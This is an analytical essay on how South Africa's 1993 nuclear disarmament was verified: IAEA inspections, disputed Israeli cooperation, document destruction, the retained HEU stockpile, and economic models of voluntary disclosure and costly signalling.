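In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), de Klerk said that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country, supplied any, or cooperated with another country on them. The IAEA could not test this denial because South Africa restricted information about foreign help. The ANC welcomed the speech but asked for more details, particularly about cooperation with other countries, according to the CIA's note *South Africa: Nuclear Weapons Program Disclosed*. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that American intelligence had been watching South Africa's foreign nuclear ties, especially those with Israel.

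The best evidence against the denial concerns the AEC's tritium. The IAEA reported in 1993 that the AEC had received some in 1977, tested a small sample and stored the rest until 1987, when it began using it to make commercial self-luminous lights. The IAEA did not name the supplier. Albright named Israel as one source. According to the journalist Sasha Polakow-Suransky, cited in the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, Israel sent 30 grams, and in return South Africa relaxed the safeguards on the use of South African yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate. South Africa had told the IAEA in 1992 that yellowcake was the only nuclear material it had exported without notifying the agency.

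If Polakow-Suransky is right that tritium was traded for looser controls on uranium, the trade looks very much like nuclear cooperation, since the AEC was studying how tritium could increase the yield of its gun-type devices. De Klerk's denial would then hold only under a narrow definition of cooperation, one that excludes tritium that went into no weapon and treats yellowcake as needing too much processing to matter.

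Israel's alleged offer of complete warheads to South Africa is also disputed. *Declassified documents on apartheid South Africa* (2010), from the South African History Archive (SAHA), reports that the Guardian published the allegation in May 2010, drawing on Polakow-Suransky's book *The Unspoken Alliance*. SAHA had obtained some of the documents through South Africa's access-to-information law. The American news programme Democracy Now! reported the claim that Shimon Peres had offered P. W. Botha warheads "in three sizes", and Peres's denial. The historian Avner Cohen, in a discussion on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), calls Peres's 1975 reply to South Africa "opaque" and believes that Israel's prime minister and the head of its nuclear programme would both have opposed a sale.

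South Africa probably did not buy a warhead, whatever Peres offered. It spent the next fourteen years developing its own crude devices, and the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* found that secrecy often forced the bomb programme to use low-tech equipment. The same article describes Israel as by far South Africa's most important missile supplier. The evidence suggests that Israel helped with missiles and supplied at least one material relevant to weapons, but it does not show that Israel supplied a bomb or the uranium for one.

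Inspectors could not determine whether another country was involved in the double flash of September 1979. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, some experts have speculated that Israel tested a device, alone or with South Africa. South Africa's enrichment records could help inspectors assess whether it could have tested its own device, but not whether it had helped with an Israeli one. That would have required asking about foreign cooperation.

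The restriction may also have made it harder to see what was leaving South Africa. Kelley writes that in 1993 the Circle factory was making magnets of a size and strength used in enrichment centrifuges. He thinks this work may have benefited the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied enrichment technology to Iran and Libya, but he does not claim to have traced a sale. All this casts more doubt on de Klerk's account of South Africa's foreign relations than on the IAEA's finding that the six devices were gone.

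### Who could see the designs

The inspectors also had to keep some information secret from one another. The IAEA's inspectors typically include nationals of more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons, and the agency must not teach its staff how to build a bomb. Someone therefore had to examine South Africa's weapons designs without sharing them with the IAEA.

Kelley, an American with weapons clearance, says the IAEA and South Africa agreed that he would conduct every interview in which design details came up. A Russian contractor with suitable clearance helped with part of the work in June. Kelley could not share the designs with the IAEA, so he wrote a statement for Hans Blix, the Director General, that gave his findings without revealing the designs. Kelley recalls that some people from countries without nuclear weapons tried aggressively to get design information.

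In the PNNL conversations, Perricos remembers the arrangement differently. He says South Africa did not want nuclear weapons experts to see the design or photographs of it, because the design was its own. It agreed to admit him, as head of the team, and one person of his choice from a nuclear-weapon state. Blix gave Perricos permission to see the information. The Norwegian who could read Afrikaans then joined him in the vault, although he, like Perricos, came from a country without nuclear weapons.

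Perricos and Kelley may be describing different material. Perricos was matching numbered parts to the log books, while Kelley was asking engineers how the weapons worked. But Perricos also says that anyone who kept those records would be "ready to do it all over again". If he is right, the log books contained design information, and the IAEA separated it less strictly than Kelley describes.

Limiting access in this way made the judgement about the weapons hard for anyone else to check. The uranium audit was more open because it involved more people, but even there the amount of HEU in a particular weapon can reveal something about its design. Kelley describes a later attempt to solve this problem, the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, under which the IAEA would have verified reductions in American and Russian weapons material. Engineers built "information barriers", which automated decisions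 about a secret object without showing inspectors the underlying measurements. The project ended without being put into practice, partly because inspectors might still have learned design secrets.

Blix also kept the detailed findings from governments. The IAEA wanted to control its work in South Africa after the United Nations and the United States had largely directed the inspections in Iraq. Embassies in Vienna encouraged team members to talk, sometimes over dinner, but the team handed all its records to its leader. When Kelley sent the American ambassador a short note saying that the work was going well, her mission returned it with a reminder that correspondence was not allowed. When the IAEA's General Conference took note of the 1993 report, its members had Blix's summary but could not examine the records behind it.

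### Destroying the papers

De Klerk told Parliament on 24 March 1993 that he had decided the previous week to call the joint session, originally to concentrate on the nuclear announcement. He also ordered the destruction of the programme's documents that week, on 17 March. The IAEA's chronology says the work was complete by 23 March, but elsewhere the same report says only that "most" of the classified documents had been destroyed. South African History Online puts the total at about 12,000 documents and dates their destruction to 1990 and 1991, alongside the dismantling of the weapons, but the IAEA's dates are more precise and probably more accurate.

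The case for destroying the designs was serious. Kelley notes that gun-type weapons are fairly easy to design and build, and that experts widely agree they don't need a nuclear test. Someone who already had enough HEU could therefore have found South Africa's drawings very useful. The IAEA team shared this concern when it advised South Africa to destroy the remaining records.

De Klerk went further and claimed that the country "will never be able to build a nuclear device again", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. This was an exaggeration, since the engineers still had their knowledge and the country still had its HEU. South Africa also protected some design information less well than the rest. Kelley says that officials considered papers on implosion and boosting non-sensitive because South Africa had never used those techniques in a weapon.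 A sales brochure for one of Advena's milling machines even included a drawing of a concept for setting off an implosion bomb's explosives, though it did not identify what the drawing showed.

Kelley concludes from the South African case that a government should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. The inspectors were already relying on circumstantial evidence, and the missing documents would have supplied more of it. The government could have kept the papers under joint seal until inspectors with weapons clearance had read them, or given them to a nuclear-weapon state, as later happened with Libya's weapons drawings. Either choice would have kept the designs from spreading without destroying the evidence.

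The argument about dangerous designs also does not apply to the policy papers that officials destroyed. A record of who approved a budget or what a minister promised a foreign government would not help anyone build a bomb. It might embarrass the people who wrote it, and it would help a historian or a new government understand the programme. South African History Online reports that observers later attributed the destruction to a wish to stop any successor government from reconstructing the technology. That may explain why officials destroyed the drawings, but not why they destroyed the policy papers.

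The burning that Perricos describes is easier to defend than the destruction in March, because it followed several days of comparing the records with the surviving parts. In March, papers were destroyed before any inspector could decide which ones mattered. Enough records survived for the team to check the deliverable weapons and trace their uranium, so the damage to the central finding was limited. The losses did more harm to the history of the programme, especially on the points South Africa had already asked inspectors not to inquire about.

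### The IAEA's lost files

The IAEA then lost much of its own evidence. When people looked in 2004 for the detailed records of the 1993 visits, Kelley says, they found almost none of the reports, photographs or supporting papers. The agency had moved offices several times and many of the staff had retired. Some files turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them before anyone could preserve them. Because Blix had decided to keep the findings inside the agency, no government held a second set.

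The loss means that outsiders cannot re-examine the evidence for the 1993 finding, though it doesn't make the finding wrong. They depend heavily on the recollections of people such as Kelley, whose dates for all three main visits differ slightly from the IAEA's. He also places the inspectors' preliminary visit on 24 March, the day of the speech, while the IAEA dates it to the next day. These differences are trivial, but they show how small errors can enter a history when the daily records are gone.

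The IAEA could have kept its record of how the team had worked and which sites it had visited, and still protected bomb designs by restricting the sensitive pages.

### Missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons

South Africa kept its delivery systems closed to the IAEA but opened its missile programme to US inspectors. Kelley writes that American personnel visited the sites and physically destroyed many of the country's missile capabilities. Around 1994, they cut back missile work at Somchem, the ammunition plant near Cape Town. Their measures included partly filling the casting pits for large rocket motors with concrete, so that South Africa could make only small ones.

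No international missile inspectorate existed to do this work, and Kelley calls the bilateral arrangement "unverified", so other governments had no equivalent of an IAEA report to rely on. The Wisconsin Project says South Africa gave up its long-range missiles under American pressure, so this openness was less voluntary than the invitation to the IAEA. The concrete made it harder to build large missiles again, but it could not provide the independent check on the number of nuclear weapons that delivery records might have offered.

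South Africa was much less open about its chemical and biological weapons. In the nuclear part of his speech, de Klerk spoke of far-reaching decisions against all weapons of mass destruction. He mentioned that South Africa had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and was taking part in a review of the Biological Weapons Convention. He did not say in that part of the speech that South Africa had run its own chemical and biological weapons programmes.

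Those programmes were active in the 1980s, and there are allegations that South Africa used biological agents. It had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, so developing biological weapons, unlike building nuclear weapons, broke a treaty it had already joined. Admitting the nuclear programme therefore carried less legal risk than admitting the biological one would have.

South Africa ended its chemical weapons programme before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, but no international body verified the end of its chemical or biological programme as the IAEA had done for the nuclear one. Much of what the public learned about the two programmes came through the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which reported in October 1998, more than five years after de Klerk told Parliament that "we are concealing nothing".

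## How far South Africa was believed, and what it gained

The IAEA did not conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its safeguards statement for 2010, nineteen years after the country signed its safeguards agreement. Other governments had accepted South Africa sooner, admitting it in 1995 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Some South African politicians and foreign researchers continued to doubt parts of South Africa's account for years.

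### Why the IAEA took until 2010

The IAEA accepted South Africa's HEU figures in September 1993, while its inspectors were still checking the low-enriched uranium, according to the Belfer Center. By early 1995, IAEA officials considered that part satisfactory too. Both findings concerned uranium that South Africa had already made. The 2010 finding, which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, covers a whole country and must be renewed every year. It requires inspectors to have found no sign that the state diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

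The IAEA draws this conclusion only for countries that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives inspectors more information and access. Fifty-eight countries qualified for 2010. The IAEA approved the model text of the protocol in May 1997, and South Africa accepted it in September 2002, so the IAEA could not draw the conclusion for the first eleven years, however open the government was. South Africa was responsible for about half of that delay. Despite its declared policy of transparency, the government took more than five years to accept a protocol that would make some of that transparency binding.

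The remaining eight years are harder to explain, but the slow work on the waste drums at Pelindaba was probably one reason. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) gives figures for some earlier corrections. South Africa stated in 1991 that the pilot plant had produced and used about 921 kilograms of HEU, while Albright's total is 993 kilograms. The extra 72 kilograms came from scrap, filters, powders and recalculated amounts, at an average enrichment of 42 per cent, and contained about 30 kilograms of uranium-235.

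That is slightly more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, so by the IAEA's measure the 1991 figure was too low by roughly one bomb's worth. Nothing suggests that anyone had hidden this uranium. The correction helped South Africa, because uranium-235 found in an old filter is no longer missing from the balance.

In 2004 the IAEA ended its special monitoring of equipment from the weapons programme. That same year, police found that a South African firm had been making enrichment equipment for a foreign buyer. The inspectors probably then had something new to resolve before they could rule out undeclared activities.

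### What the Additional Protocol made compulsory

Iraq's secret programme was the main reason the IAEA changed its methods, but South Africa gave it a working example of what the new methods could do. At the end of 1993 the Board of Governors asked for stronger safeguards, and in February 1995 the IAEA's staff presented a two-part package. The first part used powers the agency already had, and its most important change was to evaluate everything known about a country together instead of judging each facility separately. The inspectors in South Africa had been doing much the same since 1991.

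The second part needed new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report its uranium mines and ore plants, its factories for certain enrichment equipment, and its exports of that equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the site.

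Under these rules, less would have depended on goodwill and luck in 1992. The government would probably have had to describe Building 5000 as part of a nuclear site, so the IAEA would not have needed a tip from Western intelligence to learn of it. Inspectors would also have had the right to visit the ore plant near Johannesburg, which they saw by invitation.

The protocol would have helped much less at the Vastrap test site, which held no nuclear material. The IAEA may ask to take environmental samples at any place it names, but samples from a shaft where nobody had exploded anything would probably have shown nothing. The protocol also doesn't oblige a government to explain a past weapons programme, let inspectors question its bomb designers, or produce log books for dismantled weapons, so the IAEA would still depend on the government to do these things voluntarily.

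States can refuse the protocol, but a state that accepts it can't choose which requests to honour. South Africa had that choice under its own invitation.

The checks on the weapons themselves changed IAEA practice less. Dan Smith, director of the research institute that published Kelley's 2023 study, warns in its preface that South Africa, Iraq and Libya do not provide a single template, and that the experience gained there has been poorly preserved.

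### The ANC's doubts and the secret totals

According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the ANC was still raising questions about the programme more than a year after de Klerk's admission. Roger Jardine, who coordinated the ANC's science and technology policy, described apartheid South Africa as a high-tech "laager", a defensive circle of wagons, guaranteed by nuclear weapons. He and many others in the ANC believed that the government would have used the bombs against black Africans. Inspectors could not establish the government's intentions by counting uranium.

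Some ANC members also claimed that the enrichment process was almost entirely a copy of a German one, which the institute's report considers exaggerated. South African scientists had read the published German work, but their separating elements were different and had taken years of trial and error to develop. The programme did import valves, instruments and small amounts of uranium hexafluoride from France, and China supplied the low-enriched uranium whose source South Africa would not name to the IAEA. The ANC was therefore right to suspect more foreign help than de Klerk had admitted, though it probably overstated how much of the technology was foreign.

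The larger suspicion was that the old government had hidden weapons material. After the election of April 1994, Mandela's government took over the AEC, its staff and its uranium. It had good reason to expose any secret store left by its predecessors, and it could question the people who would have known about one. No South African government has reported finding one. Apart from the uranium accounts, this is probably the best evidence that the declaration was complete. It is not proof, because officials had burned many of the papers and a new government might have preferred to keep such a discovery quiet.

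In opposition, the ANC had complained about nuclear secrecy, but in government it kept the size of the HEU stock secret. Cirincione (2004), in *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade*, objected that South Africa had given its figures to the IAEA but not to the public, and wrote that questions would remain until it published them. South Africa also does not take part in an arrangement under which several countries publish their civilian HEU holdings. In August 2024 the energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, confirmed that the stock still existed but said its enrichment level was classified, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024).

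The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the IAEA's conclusion, though the IAEA can still check South Africa. Outsiders have to rely on estimates such as Albright's, which are at least internally consistent. He calculates that the weapons programme received about 478 kilograms of HEU, of which 385 kilograms ended up in the seven cores, 88 kilograms became scrap that the AEC recycled, and 6 kilograms were lost. Cochran's earlier estimate of 735 kilograms for weapons looks much too high by comparison.

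### South African firms and the Khan network

In September 2004 South African police found eleven shipping containers of uranium enrichment equipment at an engineering works in Vanderbijlpark, south of Johannesburg. The works had built the equipment for Libya's secret enrichment programme, which A. Q. Khan's network was supplying. Two engineers later pleaded guilty to charges connected with the order and received suspended sentences.

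The 1993 disclosures gave no sign of this trade. Inspectors had agreed not to ask about foreign suppliers, and the safeguards agreement covered nuclear material, which a workshop making pipes and valves does not have. The skills also remained after the weapons were gone. Kelley writes that Somchem, the ammunition plant, had been a key supplier of gas centrifuge technology, and that Pelindaba and Advena continued to support centrifuge work after the weapons programme ended. In 2004 Cirincione mentioned reports that South African weapons scientists were working in the Middle East, and that the AEC had secretly sold China equipment from its dismantled plants.

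None of this contradicts the finding that the six devices were gone. It does weaken any claim that South Africa had disclosed its whole nuclear past, because the government had disclosed its own programme but could not account for what everyone trained in it went on to do. The Additional Protocol would not have closed this gap either. It requires a state to report certain kinds of manufacturing and exports, but a government can report only what it knows. A firm that is breaking the law will not tell the government, and in this case it took a police search to find out.

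### What openness gained, and what the end of apartheid gained

South Africa's standing in nuclear diplomacy changed quickly. In 1993 it joined the Zangger Committee, which lists the equipment that NPT members may export only under safeguards, and in 1995 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. That same year, the NPT's members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a limited time. South Africa supported indefinite extension and proposed principles on non-proliferation and disarmament to go with it, which helped doubtful countries without nuclear weapons accept the result. In 1996 it helped bring about the Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone and is named after the site where South Africa's bomb programme began.

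South Africa's new standing lasted. In 2010 President Barack Obama said that the country had "special standing in being a moral leader" on non-proliferation. Buthelezi (2025) reports in *South Africa warns of nuclear weapons risk* that 48 governments took part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2025 plenary in Cape Town.

Most of these gains came after the 1994 election, which suggests that openness was not the only cause. Only the Zangger Committee admitted South Africa before then, in 1993, when the talks to end apartheid were already well advanced. African states in particular would hardly have let an apartheid government lead the work on a treaty for the continent. Without majority rule, a full confession would probably have brought South Africa some technical cooperation but little influence.

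Majority rule alone would not have been enough either. Article 6 of the Treaty of Pelindaba requires every member to declare any capability to make nuclear explosives, destroy any devices it has made, and let the IAEA verify this. South Africa had already done these things, so it could join without further inspections or embarrassment. Because the disarmament was public, South African diplomats could also use it as an argument in 1995.

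If de Klerk had stayed silent, Mandela's government could have announced the programme in 1994 and received much the same diplomatic credit, perhaps more. By disclosing it himself, de Klerk brought the gains forward by about a year and gave his own side a share of the credit.

### The uranium South Africa kept

South Africa also kept its HEU. Kelley attributes this to trust, and contrasts it with Libya, where the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride. But he adds that the IAEA does not decide whom to trust. Any country that complies with its safeguards agreement may hold weapon-grade uranium, so South Africa did not need anyone's permission, though it did have to withstand pressure from other governments.

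American concern grew after armed intruders broke into Pelindaba in November 2007. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative news organisation, reports that two armed groups took part, and that the raid convinced senior American officials that the vault lacked adequate protection against terrorists. South African officials called it a routine burglary. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019) partly supports this account. According to it, four attackers raided an emergency control centre, reportedly to steal computers, and an IAEA security team found no evidence of a threat to sensitive nuclear areas. But even if the raiders only wanted computers, they had got into a site that held enough uranium for several bombs. There had also been a theft at the site in 2005, and there was another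 breach in April 2012.

Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma in August 2011, warning that a terrorist nuclear attack would be a "global catastrophe", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*. He wrote again in 2013. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, the offer was that South Africa could either dilute the HEU to low-enriched uranium or exchange it for low-enriched uranium worth $5 million. Zuma refused, as South Africa had earlier refused President George W. Bush. By March 2015 the dispute was endangering an important agreement between the two countries, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fissile hoard threatens key SA-US deal* (2015).

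The refusal had little to do with practical need for the uranium. South Africa converted the SAFARI reactor to low-enriched fuel by 2009 and finished converting its production of medical isotopes in August 2017, partly with American money. It also sent 6.3 kilograms of American-supplied highly enriched uranium back to the United States in 2011. Its officials admitted they had no current use for the weapons material.

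South Africa's reasons for keeping the uranium were political. The foreign minister, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, said that handing it over would amount to admitting that South Africa could not be "a safe custodian of the technology", according to IOL's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country*. Abdul Minty, a senior South African diplomat, had argued in 2006 that reducing civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium was linked to reducing the nuclear-weapon states' much larger military stocks. The uranium gave South Africa something to bargain with, and giving it up would have meant accepting that only some countries could be trusted with such material.

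The American government believed that South Africa had told the truth, which is what the inspections were meant to establish. Reporters from the Center for Public Integrity interviewed more than 65 officials, experts and others in the United States and South Africa over ten months, and no current or former American official expressed concern that South Africa wanted to rebuild its weapons. The Americans were worried about physical security, such as fences and guards.

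Albright estimates that South Africa held 700 to 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) at the end of 2014, not much less than in 1991. The stock has fallen little because a reactor burns only part of the uranium-235 in its fuel, and much of the uranium left in the spent fuel still counts as HEU. Washington worries most about the 220 to 250 kilograms of unused uranium enriched to 80 or 90 per cent, which is enough for about four devices of South Africa's old design.

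No newer public estimate is as detailed. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the IPFM, an international expert group, estimates that countries without nuclear weapons held about 4 tonnes of unused HEU at the start of 2025, all under safeguards, but gives no separate figure for South Africa. If South Africa's unused stock has not changed much since 2014, it makes up roughly 5 to 8 per cent of that total. An undated parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly, a South African website that monitors Parliament, says that the HEU has been neither diluted nor sent to the United States. It also says that a monitoring system links the store to IAEA headquarters around the clock, and that inspectors make planned and unplanned visits.

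South Africa may soon enrich uranium again. In its 2008 nuclear policy, the government said it would look into rebuilding an enrichment capacity for peaceful purposes (Institute for Security Studies, *South Africa not Playing a Double Nuclear Game*). In October 2026 Necsa, the state corporation that succeeded the AEC, signed a binding outline agreement with Quantum Leap Energy to build a test facility and then a commercial plant at Pelindaba. According to World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026), the plant would make advanced-reactor fuel containing between 5 and 20 per cent uranium-235, and Quantum Leap's parent company traces its origins to the South African enrichment programme of the 1980s. Fuel just below 20 per cent is not HEU, but the same technology could in principle enrich it further. This time, the IAEA would have the right to measure the feed,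 the product and the tails from the first day of operation.

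## When disclosing more than required makes a claim credible

South Africa showed inspectors much more than its safeguards agreement required. Whether that was a good reason to believe its claims depends on what a government with something to hide would have done in its place. Economists have studied a similar problem since about 1980 in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do.

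### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller gains nothing from vagueness, so he might as well give the exact number.

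The argument works only for claims that other people can check easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. Inspectors could test the statement in De Klerk's speech that all the weapons uranium was accounted for, but not his statement that the government had never intended to use the bombs offensively.

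Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't falsify them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom admits that this version makes the very strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as each piece of data. For a nuclear inspector, verifying that statement is the problem of completeness, which was the hardest part of the work in South Africa.

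Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to review only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. Inspectors are in the same position when the host government picks the documents. The IAEA team partly avoided this problem by choosing the enrichment records at random and adding sites of its own choice to South Africa's list.

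### Five states with something to hide

Suppose a state is equally likely to be hiding 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 bombs' worth of uranium. Whatever the amount, it wants other governments to think it is hiding as little as possible, and it can prove the true amount for free.

If all five stay silent, the audience can only guess the average, 2. States 0 and 1 would do better to prove their amounts. Once they do, the audience knows that a silent state must be hiding 2, 3 or 4, so its estimate rises to 3 and state 2 discloses as well. That leaves states 3 and 4, with an average of 3.5, so state 3 discloses too. Only state 4 is still silent, so the audience knows it is hiding 4. Economists call this unravelling.

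However, proving a claim usually has a downside. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a model in which disclosure has a fixed cost. As Richarson (2001) summarises the result in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the higher the cost, the better the news must be before a manager will disclose it. A company's disclosure might help a competitor, while a state's might reveal a bomb design or a supplier.

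Suppose that proof costs each state as much as 1.2 bombs' worth of suspicion. A state that hides h bombs' worth now discloses only if

h + 1.2 < the audience's estimate for a silent state.

When every state is silent, the estimate for each is 2. State 0 discloses because it would then end up at 1.2, but state 1 stays silent because it would end up at 2.2. The average for the four silent states is then 2.5, so state 1 discloses too. The estimate for the other three rises to 3, and the process stops because state 2 would end up at 3.2 if it proved what it hides. State 2 therefore stays silent, even though people think it hides more than it does.

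This example has a second stable outcome. If the audience assumes from the start that a silent state hides 3 or 4, its estimate is 3.5. State 2 then prefers to disclose at 3.2, which makes the audience's assumption correct. A state's disclosure can therefore depend on how much the audience expects an honest state to show. The IAEA General Conference's 1991 resolution may have had this effect, because calling full disclosure essential made silence look worse.

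A state may also have no proof to give. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and appear to know nothing.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten states, two at each level, and that one of each pair has lost its records. Proof is free for the others. States 0, 1 and 2 disclose if they have records. The silent group consists of the five states without records, which hide 10 bombs' worth between them, and the two states with records that hide 3 and 4. Together these seven states hide 17 bombs' worth, an average of about 2.4 each. State 4 now looks much better than it did when every state had records.

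| Conditions | Who discloses | Audience's estimate for a silent state |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is free | States 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Proof costs 1.2 | States 0 and 1 | 3 |
| Proof costs 1.2 and the audience expects more openness | States 0, 1 and 2 | 3.5 |
| Proof is free but half the states have no records | States 0, 1 and 2, if they have records | About 2.4 |
| Proof is free but one state in ten has no records | States 0, 1, 2 and 3, if they have records | About 3.3 |

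The last two rows show that silence is more damaging when the audience is fairly sure that a state has something to show. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye reaches the related result that a firm discloses more when investors are more likely to find out whether it has received information.

South Africa destroyed its policy papers, so if it says nothing today about, for example, a deal with a foreign supplier in the 1970s, nobody can be sure whether officials are hiding the record or no longer have one.

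### Why a voluntary act can be better evidence

Governments must submit an initial report whether or not they are honest, so a punctual report reveals little about which kind of government sent it. A voluntary act can reveal more, but only if a government with something to hide would be less likely to do it. Milgrom's definition of favourable evidence rests on the same comparison. In terms of odds,

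odds of honesty after the act = odds before × (chance an honest state would do it ÷ chance a hiding state would do it).

Suppose an observer thinks a state is as likely to be honest as to be hiding something. If 95 per cent of honest states and 90 per cent of hiding states would submit the report on time, a punctual report raises the chance that the state is honest only from 50 to 51 per cent. If 80 per cent of honest states would open fifteen years of plant records, but only 20 per cent of hiding states would take that risk, opening the records raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why the plant records were stronger evidence than South Africa's speed in signing its agreement.

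Access alone can prove little. A government hiding a test shaft could show inspectors the shed above it, as South Africa did at Vastrap in 1992, and the shaft would stay hidden unless someone lifted the floor.

### Costly signals

Some claims can't be proved, so a government may have to show its sincerity by doing something that an insincere government would find too burdensome. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 treated higher education as a way for talented workers to signal their ability to employers. The signal works if talented workers find education easier than others do, so that only they think a degree is worth the trouble.

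Grossman points out that buyers in one of Spence's later models need to know how signals have correlated with quality in the past. Nobody had such knowledge about nuclear disarmament in 1993, because no other country had built its own bombs and given them up. Observers had to reason from South Africa's incentives instead.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs in advance, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it.

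South Africa incurred sunk costs when it dismantled six devices and filled the shafts at Vastrap with sand and concrete. The expense showed that it wanted acceptance abroad, but not that it had hidden nothing, because a government secretly keeping a seventh device could have paid for the same work and would have had more reason to. The dismantling also could not work as a signal until 1993, because South Africa had kept it secret until then.

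Joining the NPT bound South Africa more firmly, since the government could not cancel its safeguards agreement while it stayed in the treaty. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitment and signalling as separate ways such institutions can influence states. For South Africa, the treaty was a useful commitment but a poor signal, because Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a member.

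De Klerk also put his credibility at risk by telling Parliament that the government was concealing nothing. If inspectors had then found a bomb, he would have lost that credibility at home and abroad in the middle of negotiations on the country's future. His statement worked like a warranty. Grossman argues that when buyers can't judge quality directly, a seller can offer a guarantee against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down, and that buyers become suspicious of anything less than a full guarantee. South Africa's invitation to inspect "anywhere, any time, any place" came close to a full guarantee, though the words "within reason" qualified it and no court could enforce it.

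*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that mobilising an army sinks costs and ties hands at once, and that a state can bluff this way. The model concerns threats of war, so it doesn't transfer directly to disarmament, but it gives a reason not to treat every expensive gesture as sincere.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has applied the idea of costly signals to reassurance, where a state tries to convince others that it is not a threat. A reassuring gesture must be too risky for an aggressive state to make but safe enough for a peaceful one. By this test, South Africa's disarmament was only moderately reassuring. South Africa had settled its conflict with Angola and Cuba before de Klerk approved the dismantling, so giving up the weapons was not very risky. But opening the records would have been far riskier for a government with hidden uranium than for one without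 it.

### When inspection reveals too much

A state that proves it has few weapons may also show an enemy where they are. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to make a state's weapons visible enough for others to trust it, but not so visible that the state becomes less secure. Often no arrangement does both, and states go on arming even though an agreement would be cheaper. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also describes the technical difficulty of proving compliance without helping the other side's spies, but adds that arms control depends on whether adversaries want to negotiate at all.

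South Africa would have faced this trade-off in the 1980s. Its strategy depended on keeping other governments uncertain, and inspectors who counted its handful of bombs would have ended that uncertainty. South Africa avoided the trade-off by disarming before it invited inspectors, although this left weaker evidence about the weapons. It still faced the trade-off over conventional military secrets.

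### Five conditions, and how South Africa met them

The arguments above can be put into one rough inequality. None of these papers states it in this form. A state gains by disclosing if

v · r · (s − h) + e · D > c.

Here h is what the state is really hiding, and s is what the audience will assume the state is hiding if it stays silent. The state gains v from each bomb's worth of suspicion it removes, and r is how far its proof moves the audience from s towards h, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The chance of exposure is e, D is how much more damage exposure does than confessing, and c is the burden of disclosure.

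In the example, State 0 has v = 1, s = 2 and c = 1.2. Fully convincing proof is worth 2, which exceeds c, so the state discloses. If the audience only half believes the proof, the gain falls to 1 and the state stays silent. Adding a one-in-four chance of exposure with damage of 2 raises the left side to 1.5, so the state discloses again.

Five conditions follow. Voluntary disclosure is most likely, and most convincing, when:

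- the state has little left to protect;
- it has evidence that others can check;
- both sides trust whoever does the checking;
- the state needs the audience to believe it;
- there is a real chance that the truth will come out anyway.

South Africa met the first condition fairly well by March 1993. Its weapons were gone, the threat that had justified them had ended, and Armscor had destroyed most of the designs. The government still withheld what it wanted to protect, mainly information about its foreign suppliers and delivery systems. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, offers a theory of why managers who can prove what they say still disclose selectively. South Africa's choices fit an explanation based on avoiding harm, because disclosing the withheld subjects could have led to prosecutions or given away military secrets. However, the government had reduced the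 risks of disclosure partly by burning papers, some of which would have been evidence.

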